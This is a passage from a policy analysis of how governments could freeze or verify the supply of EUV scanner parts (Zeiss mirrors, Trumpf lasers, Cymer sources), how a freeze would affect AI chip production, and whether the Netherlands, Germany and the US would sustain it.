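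Huawei is also trying to replace the imported parts. Besides investing in lens making, it has backed Beijing RSLaser, which develops DUV light sources, through its venture arm. If RSLaser and the lens makers succeed, the supply of used Zeiss lenses will no longer limit Chinese production, and inspectors will learn little about it by counting Western parts.

### Why EUV mirrors may be harder to divert

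China has no legal stock of EUV scanners to take mirrors from. SMIC bought one, but according to Tom's Hardware it is still in the Netherlands. The supply elsewhere is also small. ASML counts 340 EUV scanners in all, including retired ones, which is fewer than the lithography systems it sells in two years.

EUV optics are probably also harder to fit into another machine, because the new owner would need a control system that could hold the mirrors in position. Someone with mirrors from two different scanner models couldn't simply combine them, because each mirror's coating suits only the angle at which light is meant to hit it.

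The best evidence comes from the Chinese prototype in Shenzhen. Its well-funded team buys and salvages foreign parts but has struggled to get optics as good as Zeiss's, so it apparently couldn't find enough of these mirrors. But Reuters reports that graduates there take apart components from EUV scanners. If so, some EUV parts have reached China, though Reuters doesn't say how or whether they include mirrors.

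### Did an EUV scanner reach China?

On 19 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders that one of its EUV machines may have reached China. He raised the concern in a series of meetings, including one in April. Unnamed senior US officials said that ASML had also exported EUV-related equipment to China, including gear for transporting the machines. The officials refused to provide evidence, and the Commerce Department didn't answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

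ASML denied both claims, saying it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

ASML's denial is broad but leaves two gaps. Parts that do the same job in an unlisted product don't count as "specially designed" under US law, so ASML and the US officials could both be right if the shipments contained equipment also used in other scanners. The denial also covers only what ASML itself shipped, so it would still be true if someone else resold an EUV part to a Chinese buyer.

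After the April meeting, ASML supported its case by circulating a document in Washington that lists 314 EUV machines in use and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). ASML says it automatically detects when a scanner behaves abnormally or loses its connection, and that customers can't move one without its help. Its chief executive says every machine either is in use and monitored or has been dismantled and returned, according to *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*.

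These arguments make a working ASML EUV scanner in China very unlikely. Its disappearance would have shown up in ASML's data, and its new owner would have had to run it without ASML's service. The arguments are less convincing for parts from retired scanners, which presumably no longer send data, so outsiders have to trust ASML's records of those parts.

No evidence for the US suspicion seems to have become public since then, though US officials may have intelligence they can't publish. By late November the two countries were arguing about the MATCH Act. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). With an independent inventory, inspectors could have checked the 340 machines one by one, and ASML wouldn't have had to vouch for itself.

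### How a count would work

Inspectors would keep a balance for each type of part, much as an accountant does for money:

opening stock + new parts + returned parts = installed parts + issued spares + scrapped parts + closing stock + unexplained difference

Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for uranium and plutonium. They have to tolerate small unexplained differences because factories handle much of the material as powder or liquid, which can't be measured perfectly. Mirrors and lasers are separate objects with serial numbers, so there should be no unexplained difference.

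The work would go roughly like this:

1. Zeiss, Trumpf and ASML San Diego declare every part they finish. Inspectors check the serial numbers before anything leaves Oberkochen, Ditzingen or San Diego.
2. In Veldhoven, inspectors assign each set of optics, drive laser and light source to one numbered scanner.
3. Chip factories report where their scanners are. Inspectors visit and compare the parts inside with the record.
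4. A factory receives a spare only when it returns the old part or proves that it has destroyed it.
5. Inspectors watch the suppliers destroy rejected and worn-out parts, or keep them under seal.

Inspectors would need to track rejected parts as closely as good ones. Alignment can make some rejects usable, as it did on the Engineering Test Stand, and a mirror Zeiss rejects today might still be better than any China can make. Zeiss doesn't publish how many mirrors it rejects, so inspectors would have to start counting when polishing begins, or at least before the final test.

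A ban at Zeiss adds little if ASML already obeys one, but counting parts at Zeiss would give inspectors a check on ASML's figures. ASML could hide an extra scanner from inspectors in Veldhoven by falsifying its own records, but if there were also inspectors at the suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf would have to falsify theirs too.

A complete freeze on new scanners would make inspectors' job easier, because Zeiss would have almost no reason to deliver projection optics and even one new set would need an explanation. Inspectors would spend most of their time on spares.

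### The count for 2025

ASML recognised revenue on 48 EUV scanners in 2025. Each scanner needs one set of projection optics and one drive laser, so inspectors doing a simple count would expect 48 of each, but the suppliers also deliver parts for scanners that ASML hasn't finished.

ASML used to take about 22 weeks to build a scanner. At 48 scanners a year, it would have had about 20 under construction at any time (48 × 22 / 52). It plans to build about 65 in 2026. If it had already reached that pace by the end of 2025, it would have had about 28 under construction (65 × 22 / 52), and Zeiss would have delivered 8 more sets of optics than ASML sold scanners.

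Collector use has to be estimated separately. With 314 scanners running in the spring of 2026, an average of about 270 were probably running during 2025. Based on the 2019 figures, each would have used nine or ten collectors a year. If collectors now last three times as long, each scanner uses about three a year, or about 810 a year for all 270.

The table puts these estimates together. Only the 48 sales are a reported figure. It assumes that optics and collectors arrive when construction begins, and that ASML keeps no other stock:

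| | Sets of projection optics | Collectors |
|---|---|---|
| In unfinished scanners at the start of the year | 20 | 20 |
| New deliveries from Zeiss | 56 | 866 |
| **Total to account for** | **76** | **886** |
| In the 48 scanners sold | 48 | 48 |
| Sent to factories as spares | 0 | 810 |
| In unfinished scanners at the end of the year | 28 | 28 |
| **Unexplained** | **0** | **0** |

Drive lasers would follow roughly the same pattern as the optics, though Trumpf may deliver them at a different stage.

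The eight extra sets of mirrors show why inspectors would have to visit Veldhoven. If ASML had already cut construction to 16 weeks by the end of the year, it would have had only 20 unfinished scanners, and Zeiss would have delivered 48 sets instead of 56. ASML's sales figure is the same in both cases, so someone who relied on it alone couldn't tell whether eight sets were in half-built scanners or had gone missing. Revenue is also a poor guide to timing, because ASML can ship a scanner months before it records the sale.

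Inspectors could check all 76 sets of optics in person. For collectors they would probably rely on samples. If some records falsely say that a collector is in a certain place, the number that inspectors need to check is approximately:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the total number of records, d is the number of false ones, and β is the risk inspectors accept of missing every false record. With 810 spares, 8 false records and a 5% risk, inspectors would have to check about 250 records. To catch a single false record at the same risk, they would have to check about 770 of the 810.

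Missing collectors matter less than missing projection optics, because nobody can build a scanner from collectors alone and other institutions can make collector coatings. But a hidden stock of collectors would help a factory keep its scanners running if governments cut off the supply of spares.

### What the count would miss

Inspectors would miss any parts that disappeared before the count began. They would have to start with a full inventory, including the 26 retired scanners, and ask ASML and Zeiss what happened to the optics in each one. Old records may be incomplete, especially for development machines and for mirrors that never went into a scanner. A gap could be a clerical error or a real loss, and inspectors might never find out which.

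It would also cover only declared factories, so it would include mirrors made in Changchun and DUV scanners made in Shanghai only if China took part. Even for declared scanners, inspectors would have to record light-source power and other upgrades, because the number of machines alone doesn't show how much they can print.

Know-how is the hardest thing to track. Copying a design file leaves the original in place, so no inventory shows a loss. Gore-Langton cites a 2018 US court ruling that a competitor set up by former ASML staff had stolen company secrets. ASML now keeps its employees in China away from EUV documents and training, according to *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*. That may protect the files, but it doesn't stop engineers elsewhere from sharing what they already know about the machines.

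Governments could require former EUV engineers to report where they work next, but the ASML veterans whom Reuters describes in Shenzhen work under false names. Most democracies would also struggle to stop such engineers from changing jobs.

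## How soon would cutting off parts limit AI chips?

A ban on new mirrors and lasers would take more than a year to affect sales of AI chips, because existing scanners would keep printing them. Chip factories already run more than 300 EUV scanners, and ASML adds about 20% to that number each year. Stopping these additions would only cap the rate at which factories make AI chips, so total AI computing power would keep growing. A ban on spare parts and service could reduce production, possibly within months, but the companies don't publish how many spares they hold.

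### From finished mirror to finished chip

A new mirror goes through three slow stages before chips made with it go on sale. ASML first builds it into a scanner, which should soon take 15 or 16 weeks. It then takes the scanner apart, flies it to the customer, reassembles it and tests it again. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 podcast interview that this takes "many, many months". Finally, the factory has to make the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) about 16 weeks before the finished AI accelerator ships.

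According to heise online, chips from a new production line reach shops over a year after the lithography system is delivered. Assembling the system in Veldhoven takes four months before that, so the total is at least 16 months from the delivery of the optics. If Zeiss stopped delivering EUV optics in January 2027, buyers of AI chips would not notice until about May 2028 on this estimate. No company publishes the full figure, and a scanner added to an existing line may start work sooner.

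A ban on ASML's deliveries would take effect about four months sooner than a ban covering only Zeiss and Trumpf, under which ASML could still finish the scanners already under construction. At 85 scanners a year and 16 weeks each, there would be about 26 of these (85 × 16 / 52).

### The scanners already at work

ASML counted 314 EUV scanners in use in spring 2026. Patel's March estimate was a little lower, at 250 to 300. ASML shipped 44 EUV scanners in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, and expects to ship about 65 in 2026. That would bring the installed base to about 360 by the end of the year. Customers had only ten high-NA machines running in summer 2026, and ASML was shipping or installing three more, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*.

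ASML plans to add about 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said in October that even this wouldn't meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to add more, especially from 2028 (ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)). Patel had expected ASML to reach only a little over 100 a year by 2030, even if it expanded very aggressively. ASML now hopes to pass that number two years earlier, so a freeze would prevent more growth than it seemed to in the spring.

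The table shows how many scanners would exist if a ban began in January 2027:

| | ASML's plan | No new optics or lasers | No new scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| End of 2027 | 445 | 386 | 360 |
| End of 2028 | 555 | 386 | 360 |

A scanner takes about a year after delivery to affect chip sales, so the number of scanners factories have at the end of 2027 largely determines how many chips they can sell in 2028. A ban on optics and lasers would leave factories with 13% fewer scanners than planned for making the chips sold in 2028, and 30% fewer for those sold in 2029. A ban on the scanners themselves would leave them with 19% and 35% fewer. Chip output would fall short of plan by somewhat more, because the missing scanners would be faster than the older ones already in use.

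The existing EUV scanners wouldn't wear out soon if ASML kept servicing them. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, though most are simpler than an EUV scanner.

### What one scanner can make

Each time a scanner exposes a whole wafer counts as one pass. A wafer needs one pass for every EUV layer, or more if a layer takes several exposures, so:

wafers per year = wafers per hour × working hours / EUV passes per wafer

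Patel assumes a scanner is available 90% of the time, or 7,884 hours a year, and that a 3 nm wafer needs 20 EUV passes. Live in the Future, a website about technology, gives about 19 passes for the cheaper version of TSMC's 3 nm process.

Scanner speed is much less certain. ASML rates its current model at 220 wafers an hour, while Patel uses 75. The best check is a 2021 ASML presentation, which Chen summarises in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. In the second quarter of that year, 92 to 102 scanners exposed about 11 million wafers, or roughly 52 per scanner per hour averaged over day and night, when ASML's newest model was rated at 160. Scanners run below their rated speed because production resists often need more light than the test dose, and because the machines wait for wafers and repairs. If factories still get about a third of the rated speed, the current model would average about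 73 wafers an hour, close to Patel's number.

The number of chips depends on their size. A scanner can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at once, and the largest AI dies nearly fill it. About 60 whole dies of that size fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. Yield is the share that work, and chipmakers rarely publish it, so the 60% here is an assumption. Nvidia's B200 has two large dies, and the last row assumes the same design:

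| One scanner, one year | At Patel's speed | At ASML's rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 220 |
| EUV passes | 591,000 | 1.73 million |
| 3 nm wafers, at 20 passes each | 29,600 | 86,700 |
| Dies, at 60 per wafer | 1.8 million | 5.2 million |
| Working dies, at 60% yield | 1.1 million | 3.1 million |
| Two-die accelerators | 530,000 | 1.6 million |

The first column is more realistic. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. One scanner working all year would therefore make about as many accelerators as Broadcom ships in two months.

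A single diverted scanner would hardly matter to a worldwide freeze. It would add 0.3% to the 360 scanners in use, less than factories would gain by raising the whole fleet's uptime by one percentage point. It would matter much more to a country with no EUV scanners, because the 1.1 million working dies it could help make each year would equal about two thirds of Huawei's production target for 2026 and belong to a newer generation of chips. But the EUV scanner prints only 20 of the roughly 70 lithography layers on a 3 nm wafer. The owner would also need DUV scanners for the rest, a factory capable of the 3 nm process, and someone to do the work of ASML's engineers.

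### How far AI production could grow on a frozen fleet

EUV scanners print chips for phones, laptops and servers as well as for AI, so AI chip production could grow for some time without new scanners. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centres with Nvidia's new Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers. Making them takes about 2 million EUV passes, or a year's work for three and a half scanners.

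At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt of annual output, a frozen fleet of 360 could supply about 103 gigawatts of AI hardware a year if it made nothing else. All the AI chips Epoch AI had counted by January 2026 needed just over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Actual production is far below that ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced processor wafers in 2025. That is about 400,000 wafers, or 6 to 7 gigawatts at Patel's rate. The conversion is rough because most AI chips in 2025 were from generations before Rubin.

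Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The number of EUV scanners has grown by about a fifth a year, so most of the growth in computing power must have come from other sources, such as a larger share of wafers going to AI and better chip designs. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% in a single quarter, when ASML could have added only about 5% to the world's EUV scanners.

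How long this could continue under a freeze depends mainly on how much EUV capacity AI could take from other products. The table starts from 6.6 gigawatts in mid-2025 and lets production grow 2.5-fold a year until it reaches the limit of a 360-scanner fleet:

| AI's share of EUV capacity | Limit on yearly production | When production reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26 GW | End of 2026 |
| 50% | 51 GW | Autumn 2027 |
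| 100% | 103 GW | Mid-2028 |

These dates are early because they are calculated as if all growth in computing power were growth in gigawatts. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so production would reach each limit later.

Patel says shifting more capacity from consumer products to AI is close to impossible, as Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Epoch AI's 12% figure suggests much more room, but it is for 2025 and covers all processes from 3 to 5 nm, while AI's share has been rising fastest at 3 nm. Patel's interviewer, citing SemiAnalysis data, put Nvidia's expected share of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2027 at around 70%. But Patel is describing a market in which phone makers can outbid some AI companies or hold long contracts. Under a freeze, AI companies might pay enough to get more of that capacity.

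Memory and packaging would also limit the shift. In 2025, the same four companies used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging, called CoWoS. Wafers taken from phone makers would be useless for AI without more of both. CoWoS doesn't depend on EUV, and its capacity nearly doubled in 2025, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000, according to Epoch AI's figures. Memory is harder to expand under a freeze because memory makers use EUV scanners.

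### Faster scanners and better yields

Other improvements would add less than a shift away from phones. Here each one is converted into the time it would let AI production keep growing at 2.5-fold a year:

| Change | Gain in output | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of EUV capacity doubles | 100% | 9 months |
| Scanners go from 220 to 330 wafers an hour | 50% | 5 months |
| Yield rises from 60% to 75% | 25% | 3 months |
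| Scanners go from 220 to 260 wafers an hour | 18% | 2 months |

The second and fourth rows are successive stages of the same improvement, so their gains shouldn't be added together. ASML plans to introduce a model that processes 260 wafers an hour in 2027, in small numbers at first. Later models should reach 300, 330 and eventually 400 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A freeze would stop factories from buying these models, but factories might get some of the extra speed by upgrading their existing machines.

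Upgrades are already a large business. In 2025 ASML upgraded scanners already in factories to the full 220 wafers an hour. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in October that service and upgrades had brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter, €400 million more than forecast, mostly because customers wanted upgrades. He described upgrades as a quick way to add capacity without more factory space. The 1,000 W light source would take longer. It should arrive in ASML's NXE:4000 series later this decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*.

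Restricting the suppliers could block many upgrades to existing scanners, because raising source power has meant changing parts that all three companies make. But a freeze would have to cover upgrade parts explicitly, because a ban on parts for new scanners would leave them out.

AI chips also improve in ways that don't involve lithography. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about 20 times as well as the older Hopper chips when two large Chinese models generate 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for each user. TSMC makes both generations with closely related processes, so most of that gain came from chip design, memory and networking. Engineers could keep finding such gains during a freeze on scanners.

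### Cutting off spares and service

Of the three measures, only a ban on spares and service could push production below its current level. How soon that happened would depend on which parts failed first.

The collector used to be the obvious part to cut off, because tin gradually fouls it. By 2021 it lasted for 200 billion pulses, about 46 days of continuous work, before losing a tenth of its reflectivity. ASML's light sources now typically run "well over a year" before the collector needs replacing, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. At that rate, about 270 scanners would need fewer than 270 spares in 2025, not the 810 estimated earlier from the 2019 figures. Inspectors could count the spares more easily, but a ban on collectors would also take longer to limit chip production.

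Factories could also leave an old collector in place. If it loses a tenth of its reflectivity every 15 months, after three years it would still reflect 78% as much light as when new. The scanner would print more slowly but wouldn't stop.

Droplet generators probably fail sooner. In 2019 they lasted just over 700 hours on average, so a scanner working 7,884 hours a year would have used 11 of them. Kaiser's slides from that year list a way to refill the tin in line, which gives operators one less reason to open the machine. ASML hasn't published a newer lifetime. If droplet generators have improved as much as collectors have since 2021, by a factor of about eight, each would last roughly eight months. Without spares, a scanner might stop after roughly one to eight months.

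A ban on Trumpf's spares alone would take longer to reduce chip output than a ban on Cymer's. The drive laser is available more than 99% of the time, according to TRUMPF, so it is down for less than 88 hours a year. Trumpf also trains ASML's staff to do more than 95% of the service work, and keeps spares on site and in a warehouse near ASML (TRUMPF). The factories and ASML could probably keep the lasers running without Trumpf until those spares ran out. Trumpf doesn't publish how long its amplifiers or seed lasers last.

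Stockpiles could delay all of this. A stopped machine can cost a factory thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*, so chipmakers already have a strong reason to keep spares on hand. With a year's warning, they would order more. A year's reserve for 360 scanners would require up to 360 collectors and, at the 2019 lifetime, about 4,000 droplet generators. If droplet generators now last eight months, about 540 would be enough. Once the reserves were gone, factories could shut down some scanners and use their parts to keep others running a little longer, though output would fall.

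Losing ASML's engineers could reduce chip output before any part ran out. ASML has about 10,000 people in customer support, who also look after thousands of DUV systems. Even with their help, ASML is aiming for only 90% availability on high-NA machines by the end of 2026. In early 2018, availability of the standard EUV machines was 40%, also with ASML's engineers on hand. If availability fell from 90% to 60% across the fleet, the loss would equal switching off 120 of 360 scanners. How far it would fall depends on how much repair work chipmakers' own technicians could take over.

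| Measure | First effect on AI chip sales | Later effect | What would soften it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new optics or lasers | After about 16 months | 30% fewer scanners than planned for 2029's chips | Unfinished scanners, upgrades |
| No new scanners | After about 12 months | 35% fewer | Upgrades |
| No spares or service | About 4 months after the first scanners fail | Output could fall below today's level | Stockpiles, worn parts, factories' own technicians |

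The four months in the last row are the time that wafers already in the factory take to become finished accelerators.

A government could also ration spare parts instead of banning them. It could release only enough to run the scanners for a set number of hours, to try to hold production steady or reduce it gradually. It would still have to control what the factories printed, because a scanner could switch from phone chips to AI chips the next day.

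### AI chips made without EUV

Under a freeze on EUV parts, factories could still make AI chips by multi-patterning on DUV scanners. China has gone furthest with this because it can't buy EUV machines. An April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and that its yields may be as low as 20%. If the cost difference is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 60%, each working die from SMIC would cost more than four times as much at a 20% yield.

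The volumes are small but growing. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, most of them with dies that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. It is aiming for 1.6 million dies in 2026 as that stock runs out and new Chinese factories open. The think tank expects China's several hundred immersion DUV scanners to be able to print that many. It wants tighter controls on these scanners, which gives it a reason to emphasise what they can do, but a rough calculation supports the claim:

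1. At 60 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, each wafer gives 12 working dies, so 1.6 million dies need about 133,000 wafers.
2. A 7 nm chip has just over 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of them need up to four exposures each. That makes about 116 exposures per wafer, or 15.5 million in total.
3. An immersion scanner running without a pause can make about 2.4 million exposures a year, so seven could do the work. At half that speed it would take 13.

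Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024 alone, so a shortage of scanners is unlikely to be what keeps Huawei's production low. The report names memory and packaging as bottlenecks, and poor yields waste most of the wafers. It puts China's total capacity at 1 to 2% of the US-led chip industry's.

Cutting off service might affect these scanners fairly quickly because, according to the report, they need specialised maintenance about every six months. ASML often does this work on site in China, and the pending US bills would restrict it.

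Huawei is also trying to get more from its existing process by redesigning its chips, and its autumn 2026 phones use an architecture it calls LogicFolding. Phone chips are much smaller than AI accelerators, so each defect spoils less silicon, and the phones are therefore limited evidence that the approach would work for AI. A new layout can get more computing out of a die, but it doesn't let a DUV scanner print finer lines.

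Chipmakers outside China would have the same option under a freeze. TSMC and others still run 7 nm production lines, and Patel's interviewer suggested that switching these to AI might supply another 50 to 100 gigawatts. Patel agreed that AI companies might become desperate enough to try it but thought the chips would be much worse than their raw speed suggests. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 does 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 trillion for Blackwell. The greater problem is moving data, which travels at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, but at only about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and about a tenth of that between racks. Less circuitry fits on a 7 nm chip, so a large model has to spread over more chips and loses more time moving data between them.

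Engineers can recover some of the loss by putting several dies in one package, as Huawei has done with its Ascend chips. They could also design a new 7 nm chip that supports the number formats today's models use, which the A100 doesn't. Patel points out that modern chips can use the same packaging methods, so the older process would still be behind. That gap matters less under a freeze, because even a poor 7 nm accelerator would add to the world's computing power.

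DUV capacity would also keep growing. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, expects to ship about as many in 2026, and plans to raise the speed of its main immersion models to 330 wafers an hour in 2027. Cutting off Zeiss's DUV lenses as well as its EUV mirrors would end those shipments, though Nikon's would continue. Patel thinks China might be making on the order of 100 DUV scanners a year by 2030, but calls any such estimate "a shot in the dark".

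## Would governments and companies keep a freeze going at this layer?

Governments could probably afford to pay Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer to stop making parts for new EUV scanners. Keeping the freeze going would be harder, because it would hurt TSMC, Samsung and Intel as well as China, and the three governments involved would probably abandon it together. No major published proposal includes such a freeze. One lists Zeiss and Cymer, but only as firms to monitor, and omits Trumpf.

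### Lithography in the published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The proposals focus more on making sure monitored AI chips are used within the rules than on finding hidden chips or controlling the supply of new ones. Only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment and caps on chip production.

One of the two is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI far smarter than people). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large AI training runs but let chip factories keep working. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and production would stop only where such tracking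 was impossible.

The draft is much stricter about equipment. Moving "AI chip manufacturing equipment", even between two member states, would need the consent of a council whose first members are the US and China, so China could veto an ASML delivery to Intel. But another clause leaves members free to trade equipment for other advanced chips, and the same EUV scanner prints both kinds. The draft leaves the definitions to an annex. New scanners could face a near-freeze or hardly any limit, depending on how negotiators wrote it. The commentary names ASML as the only maker of EUV machines and doesn't mention its suppliers.

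The other proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), calls for an international register of critical chipmaking equipment. The register's top tier includes "key optics and laser systems (e.g., Zeiss SMT lenses, Cymer lasers)". Taken literally, those are DUV parts, because EUV optics are mirrors and the EUV drive laser comes from Trumpf. They are only examples, though, so a regulator could add EUV parts. Suppliers would have to declare transfers and admit inspectors but could keep selling. The proposed production quotas apply to chips, not scanner parts.

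*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, which is the closest proposal to a compute freeze. The paper says this could delay dangerous AI by decades. Governments would shut down factories and confirm the shutdown by monitoring satellite images and electricity use. The paper rates this as technically ready, but rates restrictions on equipment such as EUV machines as needing significant work. A moratorium would also act much faster than a ban on mirrors, because a mirror ban leaves existing scanners running.

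Papers on verification mostly treat lithography as something to track. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that intelligence agencies and an international body track the main parts of the chip supply chain. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests counting a factory's lithography machines to estimate how many chips it could make. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines checks using accounts, purchase records and perhaps cameras at "highly centralized suppliers", a description that would fit Zeiss and Trumpf.

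| Proposal | Treatment of lithography | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Council approves transfers of equipment for AI chips | ASML's EUV machines |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Register, declarations and inspections | EUV machines, Zeiss optics, Cymer lasers |
| Barnett and colleagues | Restrictions alongside a halt to chip production | EUV machines |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tracking | EUV machines |
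| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Machine counts at chip factories | ASML's EUV machines |
| *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* | Accounts and monitoring at suppliers | No company in its outline |

These proposals are less independent than they look. Scher worked on three of them, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could halt chip production because so few companies make the key equipment. But they assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the most likely to end a freeze.

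Governments still have a reason to limit supply, because treaties that rely on monitoring chips need technology that isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that secure on-chip monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. A freeze at the suppliers wouldn't need new chip technology, so governments might use one to gain five to eight years.

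### From an export denial to a freeze

Refusing EUV scanners to China costs the suppliers no current sales, because ASML has never shipped one there. A freeze would end all their sales for new EUV scanners, including those customers have already ordered. *FinanceHarness* (2026) reports that ASML took €7.4 billion of EUV orders in the last quarter of 2025 and ended the year with a total backlog of €38.8 billion.

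Export denials also suit three powerful companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, because they can buy ASML's scanners and their Chinese competitors can't. A freeze would cut them off too, and they would lose far more than the suppliers. At the speed Patel assumes, one scanner could help make about 530,000 AI accelerators a year. If those sold at the price Scher and colleagues give for Nvidia H100s, around $500,000 for 16, they would bring in more than $16 billion. The scanner costs €170 million to €200 million. A factory needs many other machines to make those chips, but it can't make them without the scanner.

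A freeze would hurt some chipmakers more than others. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and a freeze would protect that lead because Samsung and Intel couldn't buy the scanners they need to catch up. Scarcity would also raise the price of chips made on existing scanners. TSMC might therefore tolerate a freeze that Intel would fight. Intel has a strong ally in the US government, which took a stake of about 10% in the company in 2025.

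### What compensation would cost

Trumpf reports its EUV sales separately. They were €971 million in the year to June 2023 and €943 million the next year, according to *TRUMPF Releases Figures for the Fiscal Year 2023/24* (2024). In the year to June 2025 they fell to €724 million, according to Trumpf. Zeiss doesn't publish EUV sales. ASML bought €4.41 billion of goods from Zeiss SMT in 2025, but that includes DUV lenses, so the table is based on the assumption that half was for EUV.

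| Company | New EUV sales lost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trumpf | €0.7–1.0 billion | Reported EUV sales over three years |
| Zeiss SMT | About €2.2 billion | Half of ASML's purchases in 2025 |
| ASML, including Cymer | €8–10 billion | 48 scanners at €170–200 million each |

Adding up the rows would count some money twice, because ASML pays Zeiss and Trumpf out of the price of each scanner. If governments replaced ASML's lost sales in full and ASML passed on the suppliers' share, €8–10 billion a year would cover everyone in the table.

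The cost of compensating the companies depends on which year governments use as the baseline. Trumpf's EUV sales fell by a quarter in two years without any freeze, but ASML plans to build about 85 scanners in 2027, which would raise the figure in its row to €14–17 billion. Companies would want compensation based on the sales they had planned, while finance ministries would argue for using past sales.

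Replacing all the lost sales would overcompensate the companies, because an idle company doesn't buy materials. Paying only to keep the skilled staff would cost much less. Zeiss had more than 2,300 EUV jobs in 2020, and Trumpf's EUV subsidiary had about 350 employees in 2017, according to Frontier | Winston. Both numbers have probably grown. If the two companies now needed to keep 5,000 people between them, at €150,000 each per year, that would cost €750 million a year, less than a tenth of ASML's lost sales.

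Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 as a precedent. Under the act, the US government paid farmers to grow less, and a tax on food processors funded the payments until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1936. A similar tax on chipmakers could collect some of the extra profit that scarcity would bring them.

Trumpf would lose more than its EUV sales. It also advertises lasers and plasma equipment for other steps in chipmaking, under the slogan "Without TRUMPF, there would be no AI". Chipmakers that couldn't get scanners would build fewer factories and buy less of this equipment. Compensation based only on EUV sales would not cover that loss.

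A few billion euros a year might satisfy the suppliers, but no government could afford to compensate every chipmaker and AI company for the growth they would give up.

### Would three governments hold out separately?

Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to protect shared export controls against a country that later breaks the agreement. ASML's reliance on several indispensable suppliers might help. It needs parts from Germany and the United States as well as Dutch permission to export, so sales of new scanners could fully resume only if all three governments allowed it.

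Suppose each of the three governments has a 0.3 chance of abandoning the freeze in a given period. The chance that all three abandon it is 0.027 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if they decide independently, and 0.3 if they always act together.

The truth lies somewhere in between. Let c be the chance of an event that makes all three give way at once, such as a war over Taiwan. Let q be the chance that a government gives way for its own reasons if no such event happens. To keep each government's overall risk at 0.3, q has to equal (0.3 − c) / (1 − c). Then:

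chance that all three give way = c + (1 − c) × q³

| Chance of a shared cause (c) | Separate chance for each government (q) | All three give way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.110 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.202 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 |

If a shared cause has only a 0.1 chance of occurring, collapse is four times as likely as it would be with independent governments. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from that cause, so adding a fourth country would barely reduce it.

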